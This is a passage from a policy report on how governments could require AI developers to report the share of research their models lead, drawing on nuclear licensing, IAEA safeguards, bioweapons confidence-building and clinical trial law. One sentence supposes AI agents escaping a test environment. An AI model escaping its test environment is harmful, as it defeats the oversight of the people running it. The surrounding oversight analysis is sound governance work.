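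Condition 20 covers modifications to plants under construction, and Condition 22 covers modifications and experiments on existing plants. A "modification" includes any alteration to buildings, equipment, operations, processes or the safety case (the documents that justify the plant's safety). The licensee has to classify each modification by its importance for safety and document why it is safe. ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before each stage, and can order it to halt a modification or experiment on an existing plant. These duties and powers apply when a licensee changes how it works, even if there has been no accident. The frontier AI laws mostly lack a duty triggered by such changes.

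Two other conditions are even more relevant to the automation of AI research. Condition 36 requires the licensee to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety. A licensee that wanted to give half its engineers' work to software would presumably have to classify the change and justify it, and ONR could stop it. Condition 18 requires the licensee to notify ONR immediately if the average radiation dose to a group of people exceeds a level that ONR has specified. A similar condition for AI could set a level for the share of research that models lead, and the regulator could lower that level as it learned more.

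### American event reports and the rule on changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, splits event reporting into a quick notification and a later explanation. Under section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72), the operator must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours for events such as an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and eight for others, such as serious damage to a barrier that contains radioactive material. Under 10 CFR 50.73, the operator has 60 days from discovering a reportable event to send a written report on its causes, its consequences for safety and the corrective action.

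This arrangement would suit an incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment, because the company could report the escape before it understood what had happened. But neither section would help in the test case, where nothing has gone wrong.

The rule on changes is more useful. Each plant has a safety analysis report that describes it and explains why it is safe. Under 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), the operator can depart from that description without asking the NRC only if the change passes a series of tests. For instance, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or create the possibility of a different type of accident. If the change fails any test, the operator must first get a licence amendment.

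The operator must keep a written evaluation of every change it makes without approval. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. The NRC has said this report "generally consists of a few pages".

An AI version could let a developer expand its models' role without approval, unless the expansion made an unnoticed error appreciably more likely or created a new type of failure. The test-case developer would probably need approval at some point, because a model that designs part of its own successor can introduce errors that no person has considered. But a six-month rise in automation could finish a year and a half before the report is due. The nuclear rule also compares each change with a baseline that includes the operator's earlier changes, so a long series of minimal increases in risk could pass one by one, much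 as small changes could escape an update under the EU's code of practice.

### Inspectors on the site

The NRC also stations resident inspectors, normally at least two, at every operating nuclear power plant. They work there full time, and the operator must give them the same immediate access that its own staff have. They can read the evaluations that the operator does not send in full to NRC headquarters, and question the engineers who wrote them.

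Chan, Winter and colleagues point to this system and the federal supervision of national banks as possible models for embedding outsiders in AI companies. An inspector in the test-case developer's offices could ask what share of the research the models led, get the answer the same day, and check it by sampling tasks.

The NRC is now reducing both inspections and prior approvals. In March 2026 it voted to scale back its oversight programme. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency justifies the cut by citing the industry's improved performance since 2000. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC kept eight of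 the resident inspectors' procedures and eliminated five, whose most important requirements it moved into other procedures.

In July the NRC also proposed letting operators use statistical estimates of accident risk to show that a change is minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* says this would let them make more low-risk changes without prior approval. As of September, the agency expected to publish the final rule in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). These rule changes may well be sensible for an industry with decades of operating records, but they also show that a regulator with wide discretion can relax its demands as well as tighten them.

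### Why a condition binds so tightly

When a statute requires a report and a company fails to send it, the government normally has to find the company, prove the breach and collect a fine. A licence applicant has to satisfy the regulator before it starts operating, so it gains nothing by staying silent. If the regulator wants a report on operations, it can refuse permission until the applicant has a system for producing one.

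The regulator can change the licence conditions after the activity has begun, without waiting for legislators. For AI research, it could first require developers to report the share of tasks that models lead, then require them to report computing power as well a year later.

The final sanction is to bar the licensee from carrying on the activity, though regulators rarely need to revoke a whole licence. ONR can revoke one at its discretion, but licensees usually start the process themselves when they no longer need the site. Revoking a working plant's licence would also be awkward, because the radioactive material would remain and ONR would have less flexible powers over it.

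Condition 31 is the more practical threat. It lets ONR order the licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process, and the licensee can restart it only with ONR's consent. A 1,200-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at £80 a megawatt-hour loses about £2.3 million in revenue for each day it is shut down. California's maximum penalty for a missing AI report is $1 million, however late the report is. An AI developer that had to stop using its models for research would also lose its lead over competitors, so it would almost certainly send the figure.

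### Licences for AI developers

AI companies already hold permits, such as planning permission for data centres and air pollution permits for the generators that power them. These permits are poorly suited to a clause on research, which has to go in a permit that covers AI development itself. An official who issues an air pollution permit can ask about emissions, but a court would probably reject a condition about who designs the company's experiments.

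In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for such a system. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would need to register with an independent body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would monitor technological developments.

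This framework was only an outline and didn't mention automated research, but a clause on AI research automation would fit easily into it. The framework covered developing models as well as releasing them, so a company that kept its best model internal would arguably still have needed a licence.

The two senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require evaluation instead of a licence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and detailed information about training. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did.

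This resembles a licence for released models, but the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore barely affect the test-case developer, which has no plans to release the models that do its research. The department could still ask how much of the training work AI had led. Congress has not passed the bill.

More recent proposals from researchers go further. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requirements for continued development or deployment, such as robust monitoring of automated research or limits on how far capabilities can increase in a given period. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international system that would ban training above a set amount of computing power and keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres. If a dangerous model already existed, monitors would have to detect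 prohibited uses, including AI research, or check that the chips ran only approved models. Such a system would restrict the research itself, and reporting would be a small part of it.

The licences in the FRONTIER Act go to the independent verifiers that the largest developers would have to hire, not to the developers themselves. If the Commerce Department could attach reporting terms to those licences, it could require every verifier to state in its six-monthly report the share of research that models lead. A verifier that left the figure out would risk its licence, but the developer would face no comparable risk.

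### Export licences for chips

American exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that ran the 2024 AI survey, can attach licence conditions on who uses the chips and for what, and can require reports. Since 2024 it has offered a standing approval to trusted foreign data centres if their operators accept inspections and report regularly. An exporter that breaks the terms can be fined and lose its right to export.

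Commerce could add a condition to export licences requiring a foreign data centre to report how much computing power its customers use for AI research and development. This would cover foreign developers that depend on American chips and American developers that run research agents abroad. It wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where American frontier developers do most of their research. If the test-case developer ran all its models in Texas, no export licence would apply.

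Even for chips abroad, the condition usually binds a seller or a data centre operator. The operator knows how many chips a customer rents, but may not know whether the customer's agents are designing experiments or answering support questions. It can't calculate what share of the customer's research the agents lead. An export condition could therefore produce a useful figure for computing power if customers had to declare what they used it for.

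### China's filings and South Korea's submissions

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the provider's self-assessment. Those rules allow a provider to file up to 10 working days after a service starts. In practice, the authorities expect generative AI companies to complete the process before launch, which makes it work much like a licence.

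Officials can also inspect a provider and ask it to explain its training data and how its algorithm works. But Article 2 of the Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The test-case developer would therefore have nothing to file for its internal models.

China's rules on the ethics of science apply to research before any release. Since December 2023, institutions and companies have had to submit certain research to an ethics committee, and riskier projects on a set list also need a second review by experts. The list includes highly autonomous decision systems, but only where they pose risks to safety or health. An AI company's internal research probably does not fall into that category. If it did, the reviewers would assess the project but might not ask how much of the company's research its models led.

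South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report to the government rather than obtain its approval. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

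The Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops AI and provides it to others, so a company with only internal models may fall outside it. If a company sells one model in Korea and uses another for research, it is harder to tell whether the Act covers the research model. Even if Article 32 covered both models, the company could submit an account of its risk management without giving a percentage. The penalty is also small: the ministry would first have to order the company to comply, and could then fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring the order.

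| Permit or duty | When it applies | Does it reach internal research? | Must the test-case developer report the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Senate framework | Developing a sophisticated general model | Probably | No, unless the licence adds a clause |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training above 10^26 operations | Yes, through requests for information | Only if asked |
| FRONTIER Act verifier licence | Auditing a very large developer | Yes, through the verifier | No, though the verifier might |
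| Chip export licence | Sending controlled chips abroad | Only on those chips | No |
| Chinese filing | Offering a service to the public | No | No |
| South Korean submission | Training above 10^26 operations | Unclear | No |

### A specimen condition

Suppose a law forbade any company to run AI research above a set amount of computing power without a licence. The regulator could attach the following condition, which borrows its structure from the British nuclear conditions:

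> 1. The licensee shall record, for each month, the percentage of AI research and development tasks done by or for it that AI models completed with only high-level human direction. It shall use a method that the regulator has approved, and shall not change it without approval.
> 2. The licensee shall send these percentages to the regulator within 14 days of the end of each quarter.
> 3. If the percentage for any month exceeds a level that the regulator has specified, the licensee shall tell the regulator within seven days of the end of that month, and explain how people check the models' work.
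> 4. The licensee shall keep the underlying records for five years and show them to an inspector on request.
> 5. If the regulator so directs in the interests of safety, the licensee shall stop using AI models for the research described in the direction, and shall resume only with the regulator's consent.

If the regulator set levels of 10% and 25%, and the percentage of the test-case developer's research led by models rose steadily from 1% in February to 26% in August, the first quarterly report, due by 14 April, would show about 5% for March. The percentage would pass 10% in May, so the regulator would receive a notice by 7 June, when the percentage would be about 13%. The second report would arrive in July, and the notice about the 25% level by 7 September.

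The developer would have to send these reports even though it had released nothing, suffered no incident and seen no catastrophic risk. It couldn't make the rise look slower by counting hours instead of tasks unless the regulator approved the new method. The words "by or for it" mean that the developer also couldn't keep research out of the percentage by moving it to a subsidiary or contractor.

The fifth paragraph is the most contentious, and the first four could work without it. Like California's proposed cap, it would give developers a motive to understate their automation. But if the regulator can never act on the reports, developers may treat them as a formality. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the power in the condition and state publicly that the regulator will never use it because of a high percentage alone, but would also need evidence that people could no longer check the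 work.

### Incumbents and political misuse

Critics of licensing worry that it would protect the companies that already dominate AI. Those companies have the lawyers and the money to wait, while a new competitor might run out of money before it received permission. Nuclear licensing gives this worry some support. ONR says that even for an existing British site, a new licence can take from a few months in simple cases to more than a year for a new installation. An AI company that waited a year would fall a generation or more behind.

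A high threshold would partly address this by exempting small companies. A general licence would also help. In American nuclear law, this gives permission to everyone who meets certain terms, without judging each applicant. A new AI company could start work the day after registering. The specimen condition would apply from the first day, and the regulator could still withdraw permission if the company broke the terms. The regulator would not examine the company before it started, but a reporting condition hardly needs that.

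Political misuse is a more serious concern. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. Merely threatening to use regulatory powers can be effective. In September 2025, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission criticised the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's remarks and suggested that the agency might act against broadcasters, which need its licences. ABC suspended Kimmel's programme within hours, although the agency had not revoked any licences. Nuclear regulators can come under political pressure too. In June 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner.

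Legislators could reduce the danger by listing the only grounds for refusing or suspending a licence, requiring published reasons, and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. The British system is a poor model for appeals, because a rejected applicant has no statutory right of appeal and can only request an internal review of the process or seek judicial review. Even a well-drafted law cannot remove the danger entirely, because a company that needs an official's permission has good reason to please that official in other matters.

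A licence would therefore be hard to justify for the sake of reports alone. A statute with a daily fine could obtain the same figures without giving an official the power to close a company. A licence makes more sense if the government has already decided that it may need to halt some automated research, because it could then use the reports to judge when to consider doing so.

### What exactly the government would license

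British law defines a nuclear reactor precisely, by its ability to maintain a controlled chain reaction without an additional source of neutrons. AI has no equivalent definition. A government could license a model, a training run, a data centre or a company, but each choice would miss something.

Training runs are the easiest to count, but the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, by a factor of between three and 60 each year according to estimates cited by Barnett. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today might therefore take between about 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 next year. Models as capable as those a fixed threshold was meant to cover would soon fall below it. If the government kept lowering the threshold, it would need to license many more companies.

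A licence for training would also cover the wrong activity, because existing models could take over more of the research without a new training run. The quarterly reports that Commerce proposed in 2024 had the same problem. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it.

Licensing the company avoids much of this difficulty. The threshold could be the total computing power that a company and its affiliates use for AI research and development, including the power used to run models that do this work. A company that trained smaller models more efficiently would still need a licence if its total research remained large. However, a company could move research to a country without licences, and a very efficient laboratory could stay below the threshold. A company would also have to decide what counts as research, which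 is just as hard when a statute requires it to report the figure.

A company-level licence would at least suit a report on automation, because the share of research that models lead is a fact about the whole company. The regulator could start with the handful of developers that are obviously large enough and revise the boundary each year. If the first definition wrongly included a company, that company would have to send four short reports a year until the regulator corrected the mistake. The mistake would be far more burdensome if every new model needed prior approval.

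## Reporting research in other fields: nuclear safeguards, biological weapons and clinical trials

A nuclear site licence governs a plant, so reports under it mostly concern equipment, operations and accidents. Governments have also tried, with mixed results, to collect reports on research itself in nuclear technology, biology and medicine. Like the test-case developer, scientists in these fields may have to report even when nothing has gone wrong and they have nothing to sell. South Korea disclosed secret uranium experiments about six months after it accepted new reporting duties. But about 40% of the members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed no report in 2024, and most American clinical trials in a large 2020 study missed a legal deadline.

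### Nuclear research that uses no nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make nuclear weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement requires a country to account for its uranium and plutonium. These accounts reveal little about a laboratory that is developing an enrichment machine but hasn't yet put any uranium in it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries choose whether to conclude one, but it is legally binding once in force. According to an IAEA leaflet, 141 countries had a protocol in force in March 2023.

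Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a state to declare the location and a general description of research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the work involves no nuclear material. The duty covers research anywhere that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf. For other research within its borders, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes. The state must also declare its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research.

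A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. It must then submit an update by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. A state with nothing new to report must confirm this, so the IAEA can tell an unchanged programme from a missed update.

Under Article 18, the reporting duty covers only research "specifically related to" developing a process or system for one of seven activities, such as enrichment, reactors or reprocessing. It excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, and work on subjects such as medical applications and improved maintenance. A physicist's calculations of how atoms absorb laser light therefore need not be declared, but an engineer's work on a laser system for enriching uranium must be, even if he tests the system only on other metals.

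That exclusion would be much harder to apply to AI, because a developer could describe a good deal of what its models do as basic research. The EU's exemption for scientific research already raises the same difficulty. An AI law would do better to list activities, such as designing training methods, generating training data and running experiments, and to cover them whatever their purpose.

The IAEA is not allowed to check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If it doubts that a declaration is correct and complete, it normally has to let the state explain first. It can then ask to visit a declared research location, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine relevant production and shipping records. They can also ask to take samples at places the state hasn't declared. A state that can't provide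 access has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA another way.

The state can ask for "managed access", which restricts what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. The restrictions can't prevent the inspectors from doing what is necessary to establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

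Countries with nuclear weapons negotiated weaker versions of the protocol. The UK's covers fuel-cycle research only if it is done for or with a country without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one. The countries where frontier developers are based would probably seek similar exceptions in any AI treaty.

### What South Korea disclosed

South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. On 23 August, in connection with its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. That is far too little for a weapon, but the method achieved an average enrichment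 of about 10% and a maximum of 77%. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

The IAEA had asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea had refused both times. In March 2004, with the protocol in force, South Korea let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It still maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material, but admitted five months later that this was wrong.

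The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* also reports that the research institute did not tell its ministry until late June, and suggests that the research institute had hoped to conceal the experiments because the amount of uranium was so small. Given the timing, the approaching declaration probably prompted the admission. The government had to tell the IAEA about its laboratories' research, and inspectors would soon be able to take samples, so staying silent had become much riskier for everyone involved.

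The declaration was incomplete. Inspectors uncovered some of the work on converting uranium to metal only through their own checks. South Korea described a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979–81 only after the IAEA asked about it based on public information. In March 2004, it had admitted to a 1982 plutonium experiment, more than six years after the IAEA found two particles suggesting such work at a research reactor in Seoul.

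South Korea's safeguards agreement, in force since 1975, already required it to report the experiments because they used uranium and plutonium. It had not breached the new duty to declare research. The older duty had produced no report of the experiments for two decades, because the IAEA had little right to look beyond what the state put in its accounts. The right of access made the research declaration useful, since a false description could now lead to a visit. The sanction probably mattered less. The IAEA (2004) announced that November that its director general had called the failures "a matter of serious concern" and that its Board agreed. But the Board did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council.

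Under an equivalent duty for AI, the test-case developer would state where it does its research and describe the work in general terms. It could do both in one paragraph without mentioning that models now led 26% of the research. The figure would become known only if an inspector read the paragraph, asked how much of the work the models did, and had the right to check the answer.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

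The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members began negotiating a binding protocol in the 1990s, and the talks stopped in 2001 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Members have instead relied on confidence-building measures, an annual exchange of information that they created in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

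The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes the forms. Form A is the most relevant to research. States use its first part to give the name, location and general activities of laboratories that meet very high safety standards for handling dangerous biological materials. They use the second part to describe their biological defence research, such as work on protecting soldiers from an attack, and to report its funding and staff numbers, which resemble the spending and headcount metrics that researchers have proposed for AI. Form F covers past research programmes, both offensive and defensive. The remaining forms cover unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research, national laws and vaccine factories.

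The duty to send these forms is political. Members agreed at a conference that they "are to implement" the measures, and later conferences have urged or called on them to report every year. The convention itself doesn't mention the forms, and a state that sends nothing faces no penalty. The head of the convention's support unit told delegates in a briefing that the measures were no substitute for verification and that members had not designed them to assess compliance (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

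His figures show both progress and its limits:

- 113 states reported in 2024, the most ever. By mid-August 2025, 102 had reported, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier.
- 67 states met the deadline of 15 April 2025, up from 39 in 2020.
- 63 states had reported in every one of the past six years.
- 35 states had never reported, down from 62 in 2020.

The convention has 189 members, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), so only about a third of them reported on time in 2025.

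Many of the reports also go unread. About 65% of those submitted in 2025 were available only to other governments. At a 2024 workshop, the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who deal with the forms, and 29% never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly did, and only 7% did regularly. The sample may not be representative, but *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists lack of analysis, low participation, restricted access and doubts about accuracy as problems.

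Those doubts have a historical basis. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange in 1987 while running a vast secret biological weapons programme, and no inspector had the right to check its reports. In 1992 Russia admitted on Form F that the offensive programme had continued until that March.

The lack of access and of any sanction has therefore done the most to weaken these reports, but they still have some value for the governments that prepare them. CBW Events notes that the work makes ministries talk to each other and shows a government whether it knows about all the relevant activities on its territory. Governments often have trouble finding out, because the officials who fill in the forms may have no legal power to demand information from other bodies. A government that joined an international exchange on AI research before passing a domestic reporting law would have the same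 trouble getting information from its own companies.

The forms are also hard to update. Members last expanded them in 1991 and made only minor changes in 2011. In August 2026, a working group provisionally agreed on the text about confidence-building measures in its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December. It decides by consensus, and its members can drop the agreed passages if they can't agree on the whole report.

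An AI exchange modelled on these forms could miss the test case completely, because a state whose information has not changed can say it has "nothing new to declare". The developer's name, address and general field of research would be the same in August as in February, so its government could truthfully say this for the year in which the models took over a quarter of the work.

### From journal policy to law in clinical trials

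In medicine, journal editors imposed a reporting requirement before legislators passed a comprehensive one. Companies and universities had long decided for themselves which clinical trials to publish, and they often left out unfavourable results. Turner and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. Readers of AI companies' posts about research automation face a similar problem, because they can't see the figures the company left out.

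In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The policy applied to trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, rose from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October 2005.

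The editors had no legal authority, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals. Their policy could not influence companies that didn't need to publish there, and it required researchers to register trials but not to report the results. Nobody has comparable influence over a developer that keeps its AI research internal, because the developer can benefit from the work without publishing it in a journal or presenting it at a conference.

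The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made reporting a legal duty for most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, except the earliest safety trials and small feasibility studies. The sponsor, usually a company or university, must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must submit summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though it can postpone this if, for example, it is still seeking approval for the product. The penalty for a violation is up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor hasn't corrected it within 30 days of a formal notice. These amounts rise with inflation. Federal agencies must also withhold remaining grant money from researchers who fail to report.

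Registration also lets anyone check whether a trial reported what it set out to measure, because the sponsor has to state this at the outset. When Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their original plans, they found discrepancies in 58 that were serious enough to call for a correction. A similar rule could make an AI developer register, before the quarter began, how it defines a task that a model "led". If the developer then switched from counting tasks to weighting them by hours, the change would be visible.

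### How many trials reported on time

Reporting was poor in the law's first years. Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably subject to the law. Only 13.4% reported results within a year of ending, although the law allowed some of the others to report later. Sponsors could also dispute what the law required, because the government's detailed rules did not take effect until January 2017.

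DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) tested whether the rules had helped in a study in *The Lancet*. They repeatedly downloaded ClinicalTrials.gov records between March 2018 and September 2019, identified every trial due to report under the new rules, and checked when its sponsor had submitted results.

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Due to report | 4,209 | 100% |
| Reported within the one-year deadline | 1,722 | 40.9% |
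| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors, and almost 12 times as high for sponsors that ran many trials as for those that ran few. Familiarity with the procedure seems to have mattered a great deal. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a reporting duty would fall on a handful of large companies with legal departments.

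Anyone can repeat this analysis, because the registry shows when a trial ended and whether results have arrived. Since February 2018, Goldacre's group at Oxford has used the same data to name every overdue trial and its sponsor on a public website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker. But publicity alone had a limited effect, since the *Lancet* study found no improvement in compliance after July 2018.

Sponsors had little reason to fear a fine. In April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma over a trial of a kidney cancer treatment. Before that it had sent only a few dozen preliminary letters. Most sponsors submitted their results after receiving one, according to an analysis by Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) in *JAMA*. The letters cost the FDA very little, so it could probably have gotten many more sponsors to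 submit results by sending one to every late sponsor.

More recent figures are better but still poor for a legal duty. By the mid-2020s, the TrialsTracker showed that roughly three-quarters of the trials due to report results had done so, including those that reported late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that only about half had reported on time. The institutes had continued to fund researchers who had not complied. By early 2025, the FDA had published only a handful of formal notices and had announced no fines.

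The public record was the most useful feature of this system, but its main weakness was that the sanction went unused. A company that missed an AI reporting deadline might go unpenalized for just as long if the agency had to decide in each case whether to act. A statute could avoid this by having a fine start automatically the day after the deadline and requiring the company to show why it shouldn't pay.

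### No physical material to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can look for physical traces. Particles from the plutonium experiment of 1982 were still in the Seoul laboratory when the IAEA took samples there 15 years later. An AI model that designs an experiment leaves no comparable trace in the building. An inspector could count the company's chips or measure its electricity use, but a chip looks the same whether it is running a research agent or answering a customer's question.

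The evidence would be in logs and accounts, which the developer creates, stores and can delete. In the South Korean case, the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal the country had made, because the laboratories no longer existed. An AI reporting law would therefore need a strict duty to keep records, without which the right to enter an office would be much less useful.

If the records survive, an inspector could learn more from them than from a nuclear sample. A particle can show that someone separated plutonium, whereas a log can show what a researcher asked for, what the model did and whether anyone reviewed the result. But unlike weighing uranium, deciding from a log whether the model led the task takes judgement.

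### Faster change

All three systems work too slowly for the test case. Suppose the rise takes place between February and August 2027, and a government has copied each system's deadlines and reporting rules.

| System copied | Deadline | Report due | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | 15 May, for the previous year | May 2028 | Location and general description of the research |
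| Biological Weapons Convention | 15 April, for the previous year | April 2028 | Laboratories and their general activities |
| US clinical trial law | One year after completion | August 2028, for a project that ended in August 2027 | The outcomes registered at the start |

Only the clinical trial model could require the developer to report the rise, and only if the law made the share of AI-led work an outcome the developer had to register. If that share kept growing at the same pace, AI would lead more than 60% of the research by the time the May report arrived.

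Annual reports suit nuclear research because an enrichment programme usually takes years to build. The Additional Protocol requires faster reporting for exports of specified nuclear equipment, which states must report every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The IAEA's Board can also update the lists in the protocol's annexes fairly quickly. It amends them on the advice of an expert group, and the changes take effect four months later. But the definition of research is in the body of the protocol, so the Board cannot change it this way. An AI agreement should put its list of research activities in an annex.

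### Commercial secrecy

A drug company can publish trial results without losing control of its product, because patents usually prevent competitors from copying the drug. AI developers depend more on secrecy. A competitor that learned which research tasks a developer had automated, and how well its models performed them, could adopt the same methods immediately.

The IAEA's confidentiality rules are a partial answer. They cover how staff handle information, their terms of employment and what happens after a leak. Kolt and colleagues propose similar limits on access to what AI developers report. Developers would give details of how they develop and use their models only to governments, but would also share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own. Figures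 on research automation would mostly go only to governments.

Complete confidentiality would remove the best feature of the clinical trial system, which is that outsiders can see who is late. But a government can disclose that a report has arrived without publishing the report. The support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing the states that have reported, including those that restrict access to their forms. A public register for AI, such as the list of developers that New York must publish, could also show when each quarterly report was due and when the regulator received it. Journalists and legislators could then see at once that a report was missing, and competitors would learn nothing useful from the dates.

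## Whether company commitments become enforceable duties

Clinical trial registration began as a policy of medical journals and soon became a legal duty. AI companies' commitments could follow the same path. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised to test their models, publish safety policies and let in outside evaluators, and some of these promises have already become law. But no company appears to have promised to keep publishing figures on AI research automation. A law that only enforced developers' promises would therefore not require the test-case developer to report the rise from 1% to 26%.

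### The promises since 2023

| Commitment | Who made it | Main promises | Who would learn of the rise in the test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, protect their weights, report on major public releases | Nobody, because the developer releases nothing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a framework for managing severe risks | Probably nobody |
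| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Perhaps the board |

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the 2023 commitments only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This makes it easy for a company to drop them. Google, for instance, could now argue that European and Californian law cover the same issues and have ended its promise. The first version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

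At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

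On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside the test-case developer could easily find the 26% figure. Whether anyone else learned of it would depend on the evaluators' contract, especially on whether it let them publish without the company's consent.

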